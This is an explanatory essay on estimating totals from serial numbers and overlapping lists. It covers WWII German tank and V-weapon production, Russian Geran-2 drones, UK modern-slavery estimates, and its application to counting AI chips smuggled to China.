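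Many series start at some unknown number. The statistician Leo Goodman, who set out the estimator in a 1952 paper, posed this version of the problem too, as Simon notes. Clark and colleagues had not found a solution in print and derived one. It uses the spread s, the difference between the highest and lowest numbers in the sample:

N̂ = s(1 + 2/(k − 1)) − 1

For the four tanks, the spread is 41 and the estimate is 67. The formula adds two average gaps to the spread because there may be unseen tanks at both ends of the range. It requires at least two serial numbers.

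Not knowing the first serial number makes the estimate less precise. O'Neill's variance formula implies that the standard error is 63 percent larger for a sample of four and about 41 percent larger for a large sample. An analyst can often avoid this by finding an early item or working out the numbering rule. The German tank types, for example, started at round numbers.

In a 1954 paper, Goodman also gave a test of whether a sample's serial numbers are spread evenly, as they should be if the captures were random. The test can detect little in a sample of four, but with a larger sample it can reveal unused numbers, such as those in the tank makers' part-filled blocks of 100, or a bias towards older or newer items.

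### How accurate the wartime estimates were

After the war, Ruggles and Brodie compared the Economic Warfare Division's estimates with the records of Albert Speer's armaments ministry. These are their figures for monthly tank production:

| Month | True output, from German records | Serial-number estimate | Conventional intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
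| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The serial-number estimate was 39 percent too high for 1940, and the two later estimates were 10 percent and 4 percent too low. The conventional estimates were between four and a half and eight times the true figures.

The comparison is slightly unfair to conventional intelligence. All three conventional estimates come from one document of August 1942, which combined the views of the British and American agencies. The serial-number work started in 1943, so its analysts had later evidence. However, the official estimate was still far too high when they finished their first tank report. Allied intelligence then accepted a total of about 40,000 German tanks, while the analysts found that Germany had built no more than 14,000.

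Popular accounts often cite much closer matches that don't appear in Ruggles and Brodie's tables: an estimate of 256 tanks a month against a true figure of 255, or 246 against 245. The second pair probably comes from averaging the three months above, which gives an estimate of 246.7 and a true figure of 245. These averages nearly match because the large overestimate for 1940 offsets the two underestimates.

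The estimates for other equipment were also good. The analysts estimated tyre production in early 1943 at 175,500 a month, and the German average for that year was 186,100. Other agencies had estimated between 900,000 and 1.2 million. The estimate for half-track production from 1941 to 1944 was 7 percent too low. The estimate for trucks in 1942 was 22 percent above the ministry's figure, although the ministry may have counted only trucks for the military.

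More than 90 percent of the estimates that Ruggles and Brodie plotted were accurate enough to use, and all those with large errors were too low. The worst were for assault guns, whose markings collectors had neglected. The Division's separate estimates for the guns mounted on these vehicles were about right and contradicted the vehicle estimates, but it didn't adopt them.

### Panther wheels

The analysts' best-known success came from the wheels of two tanks. Shortly before the Normandy landings, the Allies heard rumours that Germany was building large numbers of its new Panther tank. They had one Panther from Italy and another from the Soviet Union. Each had 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre had a raised number left by its mould. Tyre makers numbered their moulds from 1.

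One plant had made all the tyres on the tank from the Soviet Union, which dated from about March 1943. Their mould numbers ran from 1 to 9, and each number appeared at least three times, so the plant evidently had only nine moulds. The tyres on the other tank, from about February 1944, came from three companies. One company had supplied about 20 of them, and its highest mould number was 77. The average gap between its mould numbers was about three, so the analysts estimated 80 moulds. The formula gives almost the same answer, 77 + 77/20 − 1 = 79.85.

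Ruggles and Brodie estimated a 13 in 14 chance that this figure was less than 10 percent too low. If the company had had 88 moulds, the chance that all 20 tyres would have numbers of 77 or less would have been (77/88)²⁰, or about 1 in 14, which agrees with their estimate.

To estimate the number of tanks from the number of moulds, the analysts asked British manufacturers how many tyres a mould could produce, then subtracted some tyres as replacements. They also calculated how many moulds Germany used per tank for other types of tank whose production they already knew. Both methods gave an estimate of about 270 Panthers a month in February 1944, compared with a true figure of 276.

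A match that close was partly luck. The mould count measured how many tyres the companies could make, so the analysts had to assume that the companies were working at full capacity and that tank assembly kept pace with tyre production. Both assumptions were reasonable for the Panther, but assuming that assembly kept pace with parts led to a serious error for another weapon a few months later.

### Counting the wrong thing: V-1s and V-2s

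Germany began launching V-1s at London in June 1944. The numbers on the finished bombs followed a system too complicated to decode from the wreckage available, so the analysts used the numbers on main components instead, such as air grids and fuel controls. At first this worked. They estimated that Germany had made 13,000 bombs by the first launch, and German documents and interviews later suggested about 12,000.

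The method failed for June and July 1944, when it gave an estimate of 18,000 bombs but the sheet-metal shortage had probably kept assembly below 6,000. The component makers had kept working at the old pace, so the estimate was sound for components but no longer matched the number of finished bombs.

The components' series agreed with one another, but all of them measured parts production, so their agreement was no evidence about assembly. The launch rate was the useful check. The analysts knew that Germany was launching far fewer bombs than their estimate implied, but during the war they couldn't explain why. They might eventually have noticed a cut in component production, but the shortage came only about three months before V-1 production ended.

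The total number of V-2 rockets seemed easier to estimate, because their makers numbered them in one continuous series and put the final assembly number on several parts. The first estimate used only seven rockets, and the most complete one used 25.

| Period | Estimated V-2s | Actual V-2s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To 15 September 1944 | at least 670 | 1,900 |
| 15 September to 29 October | 1,030 | 900 |
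| 29 October to 24 November | 700 | 600 |
| 24 November to 16 January 1945 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 16 January to 15 February | 700 | 700 |

The later estimates add up to 3,530 rockets, 7 percent more than the true 3,300. The first estimate was 65 percent too low because the Germans had numbered their early experimental rockets in a separate series. They used up those rockets in tests and never fired them at England or Belgium, so none of the wreckage had a number from that series, and collecting more from England would not have helped. Omitting the test rockets matters when estimating the factory's capacity, but not when estimating how many rockets Germany could still fire.

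### Russia's Geran-2 drones

The Geran-2 is Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136, a propeller-driven drone that explodes when it hits its target. Russia makes it at Alabuga in Tatarstan, where the main series of serial numbers starts with the Cyrillic letter Ы. Ukrainians have been finding these numbers on wreckage since July 2023. *Ukraine Shoots Down Russia’s 30,000th Shahed Drone, Slowing Alabuga’s Production Pace* (Khomenko, 2025) shows a panel with the number Ы002, so the series seems to start at 1.

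Most of the later numbers come from the magazine Defense Express. Polonska (2024), in *Shahed production in Russia hits 2,000 drones monthly*, gives those for 2024, and Polonska (2025), in *Ukraine downs 30,000th Shahed*, adds the one for July 2025. Dividing each increase by the time between finds gives a monthly rate:

| Number in the Ы series | Date | Average monthly rate since the previous date |
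| --- | --- | --- |
| First finds | July 2023 | |
| Above 2,600 | February 2024 | about 370 |
| 7,069 | Late October 2024 | about 540 |
| 11,934 | 21 December 2024 | about 2,600 |
| 30,000 | Mid-July 2025 | about 2,700 |

The jump in late 2024 is the least reliable part of this table. The rate could be anything from 2,400 to 2,900, depending on which day in late October the drone fell. Polonska puts it at about 2,000. A bigger problem is that the table dates each drone by when it fell, and nobody knows how long it had been in storage. If number 7,069 had left the factory in late July, the rate would have been about 840 a month until then and about 1,000 for the rest of the year, so most of the jump would disappear. The rate for 2025 is more reliable, because a delay of a few weeks matters less over nearly seven months.

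Sampling error is probably small here. No public source reports how many Ы numbers analysts have read, but if they had read only 20, the formula would add 5 percent to the highest one. Whether Alabuga skips numbers matters more, and the few published numbers don't show whether it does. They rise over time, so Alabuga evidently isn't assigning them at random. O'Neill notes that armed forces now take countermeasures against this kind of analysis. Random numbers would be an effective one, because the highest number would show only the size of the range they were drawn from.

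### Checking the drone numbers against launches

Ukraine's air force reports how many drones Russia launches, which gives a separate check on the estimate from serial numbers. *Alabuga's Production Rate of Shahed 136 Drones* (Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso, 2024) assumes that Russia launches every drone it builds, and so estimates average production of 444 a month from January to August 2024 and a total of about 6,400 drones supplied by the end of August. The serial numbers imply about 540 a month over a similar period and a total of about 6,100 by the same date. The two estimates agree well, although the launch figures also include drones from a second factory.

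This method stopped working once Russia began launching large numbers of decoys. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* counts 15,011 launches between August 2024 and the start of March 2025, many of them decoys. Official figures have counted strike drones separately only since September 2025. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) estimates the number of strike drones in earlier months by assuming that they made up 59 percent of launches, close to their share later in the year.

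On that assumption, Russia launched about 15,100 strike drones from January to mid-July 2025, while the Ы series grew by about 17,200. Russia may have stored the difference, or the assumed share of strike drones may be too low; at 67 percent, the gap would disappear. Alabuga may also have skipped some serial numbers. The launch figures also include other series, so the true gap between production and use was probably larger than 2,000.

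Russia's drones have several series because two factories make them. Alabuga also uses the letters Ъ and Э, while the Kupol plant in Izhevsk uses К, КБ and КЦ, according to Khomenko. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* lists another series, КК. The 30,000 drones in the Ы series are therefore a minimum for Russian production of this type, and a full estimate would need the highest number from each series. The early Ы drones also include some that Alabuga assembled from Iranian parts, so adding Iran's deliveries to the Ы total would count those drones twice.

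Ukraine's intelligence agency HUR put Geran-2 production at up to 2,700 a month in about September 2025, according to Ukrinform's *Russia can produce up to 2,700 strike drones per month*. This nearly matches the rate from the serial numbers, but it is limited confirmation because HUR has access to the same wreckage and may have used the same numbers. Also, if HUR's figure covers every Geran-2, almost none of them could belong to the other series.

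HUR's figure for 2024 fits the serial numbers more easily. Ukrinform's *Russia increases its defense procurement for various types of Shahed drones* (2026) reports that Russia's defence order that year was for about 12,000 Shahed-type drones. The Ы series grew by between 10,000 and 11,000 over the year, so the remainder could have come from Izhevsk. However, the factories may not have delivered the full order.

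Even rough serial-number estimates can rule out some claims. In a Russian television report in July 2025, an Alabuga employee said the factory could make up to a thousand drones per shift. At one shift a day, it would have used up 18,000 numbers in less than three weeks, but the Ы series took almost seven months.

### Why production is not holdings

By August 2026 Russia had about 6,200 Geran drones of all types in stock, according to HUR figures in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's HUR reveals size of Russia's Geran attack drone stockpile* (2026). The Ы series alone had passed 30,000 a year earlier. If Alabuga kept making 2,700 a month, the series would have reached about 65,000 by August 2026, more than ten times the stock. Russia had already launched most of the drones that were no longer in stock.

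Subtracting launches from production can't give a reliable estimate of the stock because the errors are too large. UNN's *Production of jet-powered "Shaheds" in Russia* (2026) reports that HUR put production in August 2026 at about 2,800 Geran-2s and 3,000 of the newer jet-powered models a month. An error of 10 percent in that total would add up to about 7,000 drones over a year, more than the whole stock. The launch figures are uncertain too. Russia launched nearly 5,000 drones in July. If all were strike drones, the stock would have grown by about 800 at August's production rate. If only 60 percent were, it would have grown by about 2,800.

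More recent figures don't remove this problem. In October, BlackSeaNews' *Китай допоміг Росії вийти на виробництво щомісяця у Алабузі* put Alabuga's monthly capacity at more than 3,000 petrol-engined drones and 3,500 jet-powered ones. A shortage of parts could keep actual production below capacity, as happened with the V-1.

The wartime analysts used assembly dates rather than serial numbers to judge Germany's ammunition stocks. Each round was marked with the exact day it was assembled, so they measured how long ammunition waited between manufacture and use. A short wait would have suggested that stocks were low. The wait was long for most types, and the Allies decided not to bomb the ammunition industry. Local shortages turned out to come from transport problems.

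AI chips are easier to estimate in one respect, because using them doesn't destroy them. If an actor rarely scraps or sells its chips, the number it has acquired is close to the number it holds. But the maker's serial numbers don't measure how many one buyer acquired. Even if Nvidia's board numbers turned out to form a continuous series, the highest would give Nvidia's worldwide production, and numbers from a few smuggled boards wouldn't be enough to estimate the share that went to China. Huawei's numbers would be more useful for estimating China's holdings if most of its chips stay in the country.

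Numbers that the owner assigns would be best for this purpose. One of Goodman's examples was the number of pieces of furniture a university had bought. If a data-centre operator numbers its servers in order with its own inventory tags, photographs of 20 tags from different parts of the site could give the total to within about 5 percent. The estimate would include tagged servers that the operator had since scrapped or sold, so an analyst would have to subtract those.

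## Estimating a total from overlapping lists

Serial numbers can help investigators even if the maker assigns them at random. The tank method, as Simon describes it, needs numbers that run in sequence, but comparing lists only requires each item to have its own number. If two investigators separately list servers in the same country and few servers appear on both lists, most servers are probably on neither. If nearly every listed server appears on both, there can't be many left to find.

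Statisticians call this capture-recapture, or multiple systems estimation when there are several lists. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) traces it to John Graunt, who used similar reasoning to estimate London's population in 1661. *Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2014) gives the usual textbook example of a fish pond, in which someone marks 100 fish, puts them back and later catches another 100, of which 20 have marks. Marked fish make up a fifth of the second catch, so the 100 marked fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish in the pond, which would then hold about 500.

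### Two lists of servers

Here is an invented example. Investigators have 200 server serial numbers from shipping papers and 150 from photographs of servers on sale in China, with 12 numbers in common. The shipping papers therefore include 8 percent of the photographed servers. If they also include 8 percent of all the smuggled servers, the total is 2,500. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of matches:

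N̂ = n₁n₂/m

With few matches, this estimator is too high on average. Four fewer matches would raise the estimate by 1,250, while four more would lower it by only 625, so chance errors don't cancel out. The statistician Douglas Chapman derived a corrected version, which Zult, van der Heijden and Bakker (2025), in *Bias Correction in Multiple Systems Estimation*, describe as essentially unbiased:

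N̂ = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

For the invented lists, this gives 201 × 151/13 − 1, or about 2,330. The investigators have seen 338 different servers, so about 2,000 remain unseen. The variance is

Var(N̂) = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))

The standard error is about 577, and the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 1,200 to 3,460. That interval treats errors in both directions as equally likely, which is a poor approximation with only 12 matches. An exact calculation gives an interval of about 1,500 to 4,700 servers. With 4,700 servers, there would be a 2.5% chance of 12 or more matches, and with 1,500 there would be a 2.5% chance of 12 or fewer.

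The precision of the estimate depends largely on the number of matches, m. The relative error is roughly 1/√m, so an error of 10 percent would require about 100 matches.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the population is closed, that all matches are correct, that the lists are independent, and that every server has the same chance of appearing on a given list.

A population is closed if nothing enters or leaves it between the two lists. If servers only arrive in that time, the formula estimates the number present at the later date. If servers only leave, and those on the first list leave at the same rate as the rest, it estimates the number present at the earlier date. If some arrive and others leave, the estimate is higher than the number present on either date.

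Missed matches make the estimate too high. If the example lists shared 15 servers but blurred photographs hid three of the matches, the correct estimate would be about 1,900 rather than 2,330. The estimate is also too high if someone swaps a server's sticker between the shipment and the sale, because one server then looks like two.

Some entries may not belong to the population. Gerritse, Bakker and van der Heijden (2017) study this problem and matching errors in *The impact of linkage errors and erroneous captures*. If customs officers had seized 50 of the 200 servers in the shipping papers before they reached China, nobody could have photographed those 50 on the Chinese market, and removing them would lower the estimate to about 1,750.

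Independence is the hardest assumption to defend. Of the 200 servers in the shipping papers, 12 also appear in photographs, a rate of 6 percent. If the same rate applies to servers missing from the papers, the 138 of those that were photographed imply 2,300 such servers, for a total of 2,500. But perhaps the papers come from careless brokers, who also advertise openly. If their servers were twice as likely as the rest to appear in photographs, the rate for the rest would be 3 percent, which implies 4,600 others and 4,800 servers in total. The investigators would have the same lists and would still report 2,330, less than half the true number.

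The lists could also be negatively linked. Brokers who keep proper paperwork might sell mainly to regular customers and rarely advertise. If their servers were half as likely as the rest to appear in photographs, the true total would be only 1,350. With only two lists, an analyst cannot tell these cases apart.

Lists can be correlated even when the investigators never share information, because some items are easier to find than others. Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, give the example of careless human traffickers, whom several agencies may detect while competent ones escape them all. Binette and Steorts prove that if some items are easier to find than others, and each item is equally likely to appear on either list, the two-list estimate will be too low in large samples. In one of their examples, an item's chance of appearing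 on a list averages one in nine but varies widely between items, and the estimate is only five-ninths of the true total.

Only one of the lists needs to be a fair sample. Statisticians checking the 2011 UK census could arrange this because they designed the follow-up survey, but nobody can draw a random sample of smuggled servers.

### Adding a third list

A third list can reveal some of these links. Suppose, still in the invented example, that Chinese repair shops supply another 400 serial numbers:

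| Where the server appears | Servers |
| --- | --- |
| Shipping papers only | 172 |
| Photographs only | 127 |
| Repair records only | 372 |
| Shipping papers and photographs | 11 |
| Shipping papers and repair records | 16 |
| Photographs and repair records | 11 |
| All three | 1 |

The Lincoln-Petersen formula still gives 2,500 for the shipping papers and photographs. It gives about 4,700 for the shipping papers and repair records, and 5,000 for the photographs and repair records. The low figure suggests that servers in the shipping papers were unusually likely to appear in photographs. If the investigators have good reason to think the repair records are independent of both other lists, they can merge the shipping papers and photographs into one list of 338 servers. The repair records include 28 of these, so the estimate is 400 × 338/28, or about 4,830.

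Log-linear models do this more generally. They describe the expected number of servers with each pattern of appearances:

log(expected number) = μ + Σαᵢ + Σβᵢⱼ

The model adds αᵢ to μ for each list on which the server appears and βᵢⱼ for each pair of those lists. A positive βᵢⱼ means servers on list i are more likely than other servers to be on list j. An unseen server is on no list, so only μ remains, and the expected number of unseen servers is e^μ.

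With three lists and all three pair terms, the model has seven parameters and seven counts. The number of unseen servers is then the product of the three single-list counts and the all-three count, divided by the product of the three two-list counts:

172 × 127 × 372 × 1 / (11 × 16 × 11) ≈ 4,200

Adding the 710 servers already seen gives a total of about 4,900. This estimate depends on the one server that appears on all three lists. A second such server would double the estimated number of unseen servers to 8,400.

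The model also assumes no three-way term, here meaning that the link between shipping papers and photographs is equally strong among servers that reached a repair shop and those that didn't. An analyst can't test this from the data without knowing how many servers are on no list. Adding more lists doesn't remove the problem of unequal chances either. Binette and Steorts modelled a population with three-quarters of its members on no list. With fairly modest differences in how easy members were to find, the estimate was about half the true total whether there were three lists or six.

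### A lower bound from repeat sightings

Investigators with only one list can still estimate the total if they record how often they see each item. *Some ideas on teaching capture-recapture techniques in epidemiology and the social sciences* describes a register of drug users who seek help, some of them many times. Researchers have to infer the number who never seek help from how many users appear once, twice and so on.

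The statistician Anne Chao derived a simple lower bound. If S is the number of different items seen, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice, then

N ≥ S + f₁²/(2f₂)

Suppose someone monitors Chinese marketplaces and sees f₁ = 180 servers once and f₂ = 20 twice. A lower bound on the total is 200 + 180²/40, or 1,010 servers. If every server is equally visible and sightings are random, with an average of λ per server, the numbers of servers seen zero times, once and twice are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2, so f₁²/(2f₂) equals the number never seen. If some servers are more visible than others, they produce extra repeat sightings, which make the result too low, so it is a lower bound.

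The estimated minimum can exceed the true total in a market where goods sell quickly. A server that sells after one sighting can't be seen again, so f₂, the number of servers seen exactly twice, will be too small, which inflates the estimate.

### Victims of modern slavery in the UK

The National Crime Agency (NCA) knew of 2,744 potential victims of human trafficking in the UK in 2013. In 2014, Silverman, then the Home Office's chief scientific adviser, used overlapping lists to estimate how many more there were.

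The records came from local authorities, non-governmental organisations (NGOs), police forces, the NCA, other government bodies and the general public. Silverman merged the police and NCA lists, which left five lists. Of the 2,744 people, 2,523 were on one list, 214 on two and seven on more than two.

He started with a model that treated the lists as independent, then added terms for pairs of lists one at a time, keeping six of the ten possible terms. People known to a local authority had about 4.6 times the odds of being known to an NGO, perhaps because the organisations refer people to each other. People whom the public reported were much less likely than others to appear on the NGO, police or government lists. This may be partly because the public's reports often lacked the detail needed to match them to other records. The fitted μ was 9.056, which implies about 8,570 unseen victims and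 a total of 11,313. The Home Office published the 95% interval as 10,000 to 13,000.

Whitehead and colleagues objected that the version of this analysis in *Modern slavery in the UK* (Bales, Hesketh and Silverman, 2015) used the same data to choose the pair terms and to calculate the interval, without allowing for the chance that it chose the wrong terms. To measure the effect, they simulated 10,000 datasets from a model with all ten pair terms and 8,432 unseen victims. The published method's 95% intervals contained the true number only 39.1% of the time, and its average estimate was 12,193. When they fitted all ten terms instead, the intervals contained the true number 94.4% of the time, but on the real data this approach gave a much wider interval.

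They also objected to leaving out three-way terms. They started with all the two-way and three-way terms, removed the least useful ones, and got an estimated total of 5,552, with an interval that didn't overlap the published one.

Silverman (2019), in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, found further instability. Some models with only pair terms gave far larger totals, but these totals disappeared when he left out the public's reports. In similar data from the Netherlands, merging the two smallest of six lists raised the stepwise estimate from 60,300 to 146,000.

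The UK data have therefore produced all of these estimates:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent lists | 13,400 | 12,000–15,200 | Silverman, 2019 |
| Six pair terms (published estimate) | 11,300 | 9,900–13,000 | Silverman, 2014 |
| All ten pair terms | 11,200 | 6,200–20,800 | Whitehead and colleagues |
| Three-way terms allowed | 5,600 | 4,400–7,500 | Whitehead and colleagues |
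| Bayesian average of many models | 23,000 | 10,400–33,300 | Silverman, 2019 |
| The same average without the public's reports | 11,400 | 9,500–13,500 | Silverman, 2019 |

*Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020) defended the method. According to the critics' reply, *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (2020), the defenders argued that the simulations should have set the four omitted pair terms to zero, and that the criticism would discredit statistical modelling in general. The critics answered that the method should work whatever the true values are. They also cited later work by Silverman and two co-authors, in which one test found that uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true number 61.4% of the time. A correction based on resampling raised this to 90%. The same correction widened the UK interval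 to between 9,300 and 14,300.

The critics were right that the original interval was too narrow. The central figure is somewhat more reliable, since several models give estimates between 11,000 and 13,500, but the data can't rule out a total half or twice as large.

Binette and Steorts found a way to check such methods against known totals. For instance, 94 people were on the local authorities' list, and 40 of them were also on other lists. They estimated the 94 using only the overlaps among those 40. They ran 11 such tests on British, Dutch and Australian data. Excluding one test with no overlap, the estimates were typically 16 to 41 percent too low, depending on the method. They called the results highly encouraging, but the tests can't show how well a method estimates the number of people whom every organisation tends to miss.

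The UK hasn't repeated the estimate, and the Office for National Statistics recommended against doing so in 2020. In *Understanding the nature of modern slavery in the UK* (2020), Silverman called his figure tentative and probably conservative, and doubted that a repeat would give a meaningful comparison. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025) nevertheless recommends the method as the cheapest and least biased available. Researchers at the University of Nottingham's Rights Lab wrote it, and Silverman has also been affiliated with the lab, so the endorsement isn't entirely independent. They also found that the Home Office merges repeat referrals of the same person into one record, which destroys the overlap information the method depends on.

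### What a chip estimate would need

Epoch AI compares its estimate of smuggled chips with estimates from CNAS and the publication ChinaTalk. As Epoch AI describes them, none of the three uses overlaps between lists. Public reports rarely give serial numbers, so outsiders can't match the servers in one case with those in another. For example, Epoch AI notes that some servers in a Financial Times investigation may also be in the Super Micro indictment, but nobody can tell how many, so the formula's m is unknown.

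Several groups could supply serial numbers, though each would see a different part of the trade:

| Possible source | Servers it could list | Likely problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prosecutors | Those in seized invoices and packing lists | Some never reached China |
| Nvidia and server makers | Those linked to suspicious customers or support requests | Prosecutors may have supplied the leads |
| Repair shops | Those that have failed | Older and heavily used servers appear too often |
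| Sellers | Those on offer | Firms that import for themselves don't advertise |

Prosecutors' papers and repair records would probably be the best pair of lists, because they come from opposite ends of the trade and neither depends on advertising. Servers that a large firm imports for itself might appear in neither, in which case the estimate would omit many of them. Repair shops may also handle a board without its chassis, so investigators would need the maker's build records to match the board to the server in the shipping papers.

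The lists would have to be much longer than those in the invented example. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 466,000 smuggled chips by the end of 2025, which would fill about 58,000 eight-chip servers. Lists of 200 and 150 servers would most likely have one match or none. Two lists would need about 840 servers each to get 12 matches, and about 2,400 each to get 100.

A hundred matches from only a few shipments would give investigators much less information than 100 independent matches, as with tanks from a single battalion. Whitehead and colleagues raise the same problem for trafficked people who travel with family or friends. Investigators should therefore count matching shipments as well as matching servers.

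Analysts could instead compare lists of smuggling networks, because the networks' names are easier to find than chips' serial numbers. Journalists and prosecutors each have such a list, but they follow each other's work, and both are more likely to find large networks. It would also be hard to estimate the number of chips from the number of networks, because the cases in Epoch AI's table range from six chips to about 80,000.

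Companies and prosecutors wouldn't have to publish serial numbers, which they may be unwilling to do. In studies of trafficking victims, a trusted person often matches the names and gives the statisticians only the number of people on each combination of lists. For New Orleans, the statisticians didn't know which organisations had supplied the eight lists. Someone with access to the serial numbers could do the same for servers if each contributor kept its original records, including those of servers that others had already reported.

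## Scaling up from known smuggling cases

Outsiders can't match serial numbers between lists of smuggled chips, so public estimates start from the cases that reporters and prosecutors have found. The analyst discounts these for allegations that may be wrong, then scales them up to allow for smuggling that nobody has found:

T = K × r / d

The total that reached the buyer is T = K × r/d, where K is the amount in the known allegations, r is the share of that amount that was real and arrived, and d is the detection rate, the share of all smuggled items that investigators or reporters ever learn of. For example, if the known allegations cover 1,000 servers, 800 of which reached China, and a quarter of all smuggled servers are ever detected, the total is 1,000 × 0.8/0.25, or 3,200 servers.

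Because d is the divisor, guessing it too low produces a larger error than guessing it too high by the same amount. A rate of 20 percent would add 800 servers to this total, while 30 percent would remove about 530.

### Detection and seizure

The seizure rate is the share of smuggled items that authorities confiscate. It is usually much lower than the detection rate, because a seizure stops one shipment but can lead investigators to earlier ones. In a Florida case, prosecutors allege that a fake real-estate business tried to send chips to China four times, according to ZDNet Korea's *美, 엔비디아 AI칩 中에 밀수출한 일당 기소*. The first two attempts, between October 2024 and January 2025, delivered about 400 A100s. Authorities now know about all four attempts but stopped only the last two.

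Investigators can learn of a much larger share of smuggled shipments than customs officers seize. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that many smugglers each plan 50 equal shipments and each shipment has a 2 percent chance of being seized. A smuggler's first seizure ends the operation and reveals all of that smuggler's earlier shipments. About 64 percent of the smugglers would eventually be caught, and investigators would learn of about 43 percent of all shipments sent. If each smuggler planned only one shipment, investigators would learn of only the 2 percent that were seized.

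Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers worth 49.5 million ringgit at Kuala Lumpur's main airport in October, their second large seizure there this year. In June they seized 72, worth 52.9 million, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. The airport's customs director linked both shipments to a syndicate behind at least five cases that led to seizures worth more than 100 million ringgit in total, according to Reuters' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. These two seizures alone total 102.4 million, so the other cases probably involved few chips.

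None of these servers belongs in K, because none arrived. An analyst who wanted to scale up from them would need the seizure rate, s:

Delivered = seized × (1 − s)/s

If each server held eight chips, customs officers in Malaysia seized 816. A seizure rate of 10 percent would mean that about 7,300 other chips went undetected, and a rate of 1 percent would mean about 81,000. The true rate may be lower still. Epoch AI estimates that 280,000 smuggled chips reached China in 2025, and if the trade continued at that pace, the Malaysian seizures would be about 0.3 percent of a year's smuggling. Assuming a seizure rate of 25 percent would be a serious mistake, since it would give a total of only about 3,300 chips.

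Tom's Hardware noted that Malaysian officials haven't disclosed the type of chip, so the 816 chips could amount to anywhere from about 260 H100e, if they were all A100s, to about 2,000 H100e, if they were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

### The known cases

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate applies the formula to 12 cases from indictments and news investigations. It leaves out attempts that are known to have failed. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e:

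| Case | Chips | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| Eight others | 13,000 | 12,700 |

(The rows are rounded, so they don't add up exactly to the totals.)

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for 89 percent of the computing power, partly because they involved so many chips and partly because many of those chips were B200s, a Blackwell model that counts as about 2.5 H100e. An error in how Epoch AI treats these two cases would therefore affect the total far more than a similar error across the other ten.

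### Discounting the allegations

Epoch AI discounts the allegations twice, first by giving some cases their own range. For Super Micro, it assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. The lower figure is based on the indictment, which alleges that the Southeast Asian buyer had nowhere to store or use so many servers and that most of them went on to China.

Nvidia couldn't find 50,000 chips when it checked Megaspeed's data centres. Any number of them may have been smuggled, so the estimate ranges from zero to all 50,000. The evidence is much stronger in the Hao Global case, where a plea deal supports the delivery of all 1,776 chips.

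Epoch AI then multiplies the whole sum by a general accuracy factor to account for the chance that prosecutors or reporters got things wrong. The factor has a median of 80 percent and a 90 percent interval from 61 to 94 percent.

We can approximate the result using the midpoint of each range, which is 106,000 H100e for Super Micro, 55,500 for Megaspeed and 30,000 for the rest, or about 191,000 in total. Multiplying by 80 percent gives 153,000, so r is about 54 percent. At a detection rate of 25 percent, the total would be about 610,000 H100e.

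Epoch AI's result from this method is lower, with a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of answers. The difference suggests that the simulation gives more weight to the low ends of the ranges than this simple calculation does.

The Megaspeed discount may need to be larger. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia has since said it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the missing chips. Nvidia hasn't said how many chips it found there. If none of the 50,000 chips went to China, the total at a 25 percent detection rate falls from 610,000 to about 430,000.

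### The detection rate

Here is the same calculation at different detection rates, in H100e:

| Detection rate | Megaspeed sent nothing | Middle of each range | Every allegation true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,090,000 | 1,530,000 | 2,820,000 |
| 25% | 430,000 | 610,000 | 1,130,000 |
| 60% | 180,000 | 260,000 | 470,000 |
| 80% | 140,000 | 190,000 | 350,000 |

Moving from 80 percent to 10 percent multiplies the total by eight. Believing every allegation instead of discounting it doesn't even double the total.

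Epoch AI gives two ranges for this rate. The main text has a 90% interval of 10 to 80 percent with a median of 25 percent, while a footnote has 10 to 60 percent with a median of 24.5 percent. The footnote is probably closer to what the simulation used. Many models of this kind use a lognormal distribution, in which the median is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends. That gives 24.5 percent for the footnote's range and 28 percent for the main text's. The narrower range alone spreads the total over a factor of six, and the published interval for the total spans a factor of nine, so most of its width comes from this one input.

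The evidence for the detection rate comes from other crimes. Epoch AI cites detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud, and considers these crimes better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling involves some financial fraud. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, since a company that buys $100 million worth of servers leaves invoices, bank transfers and shipping papers, and an investigator who finds them can reconstruct years of deals.

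Tax authorities can estimate how much unpaid tax they miss by auditing some taxpayers at random. Nobody has done the equivalent for chip buyers, but the licence requirement that the United States introduced for five countries in November could make it possible. Officials could inspect a random sample of declared buyers and count how many no longer have their chips.

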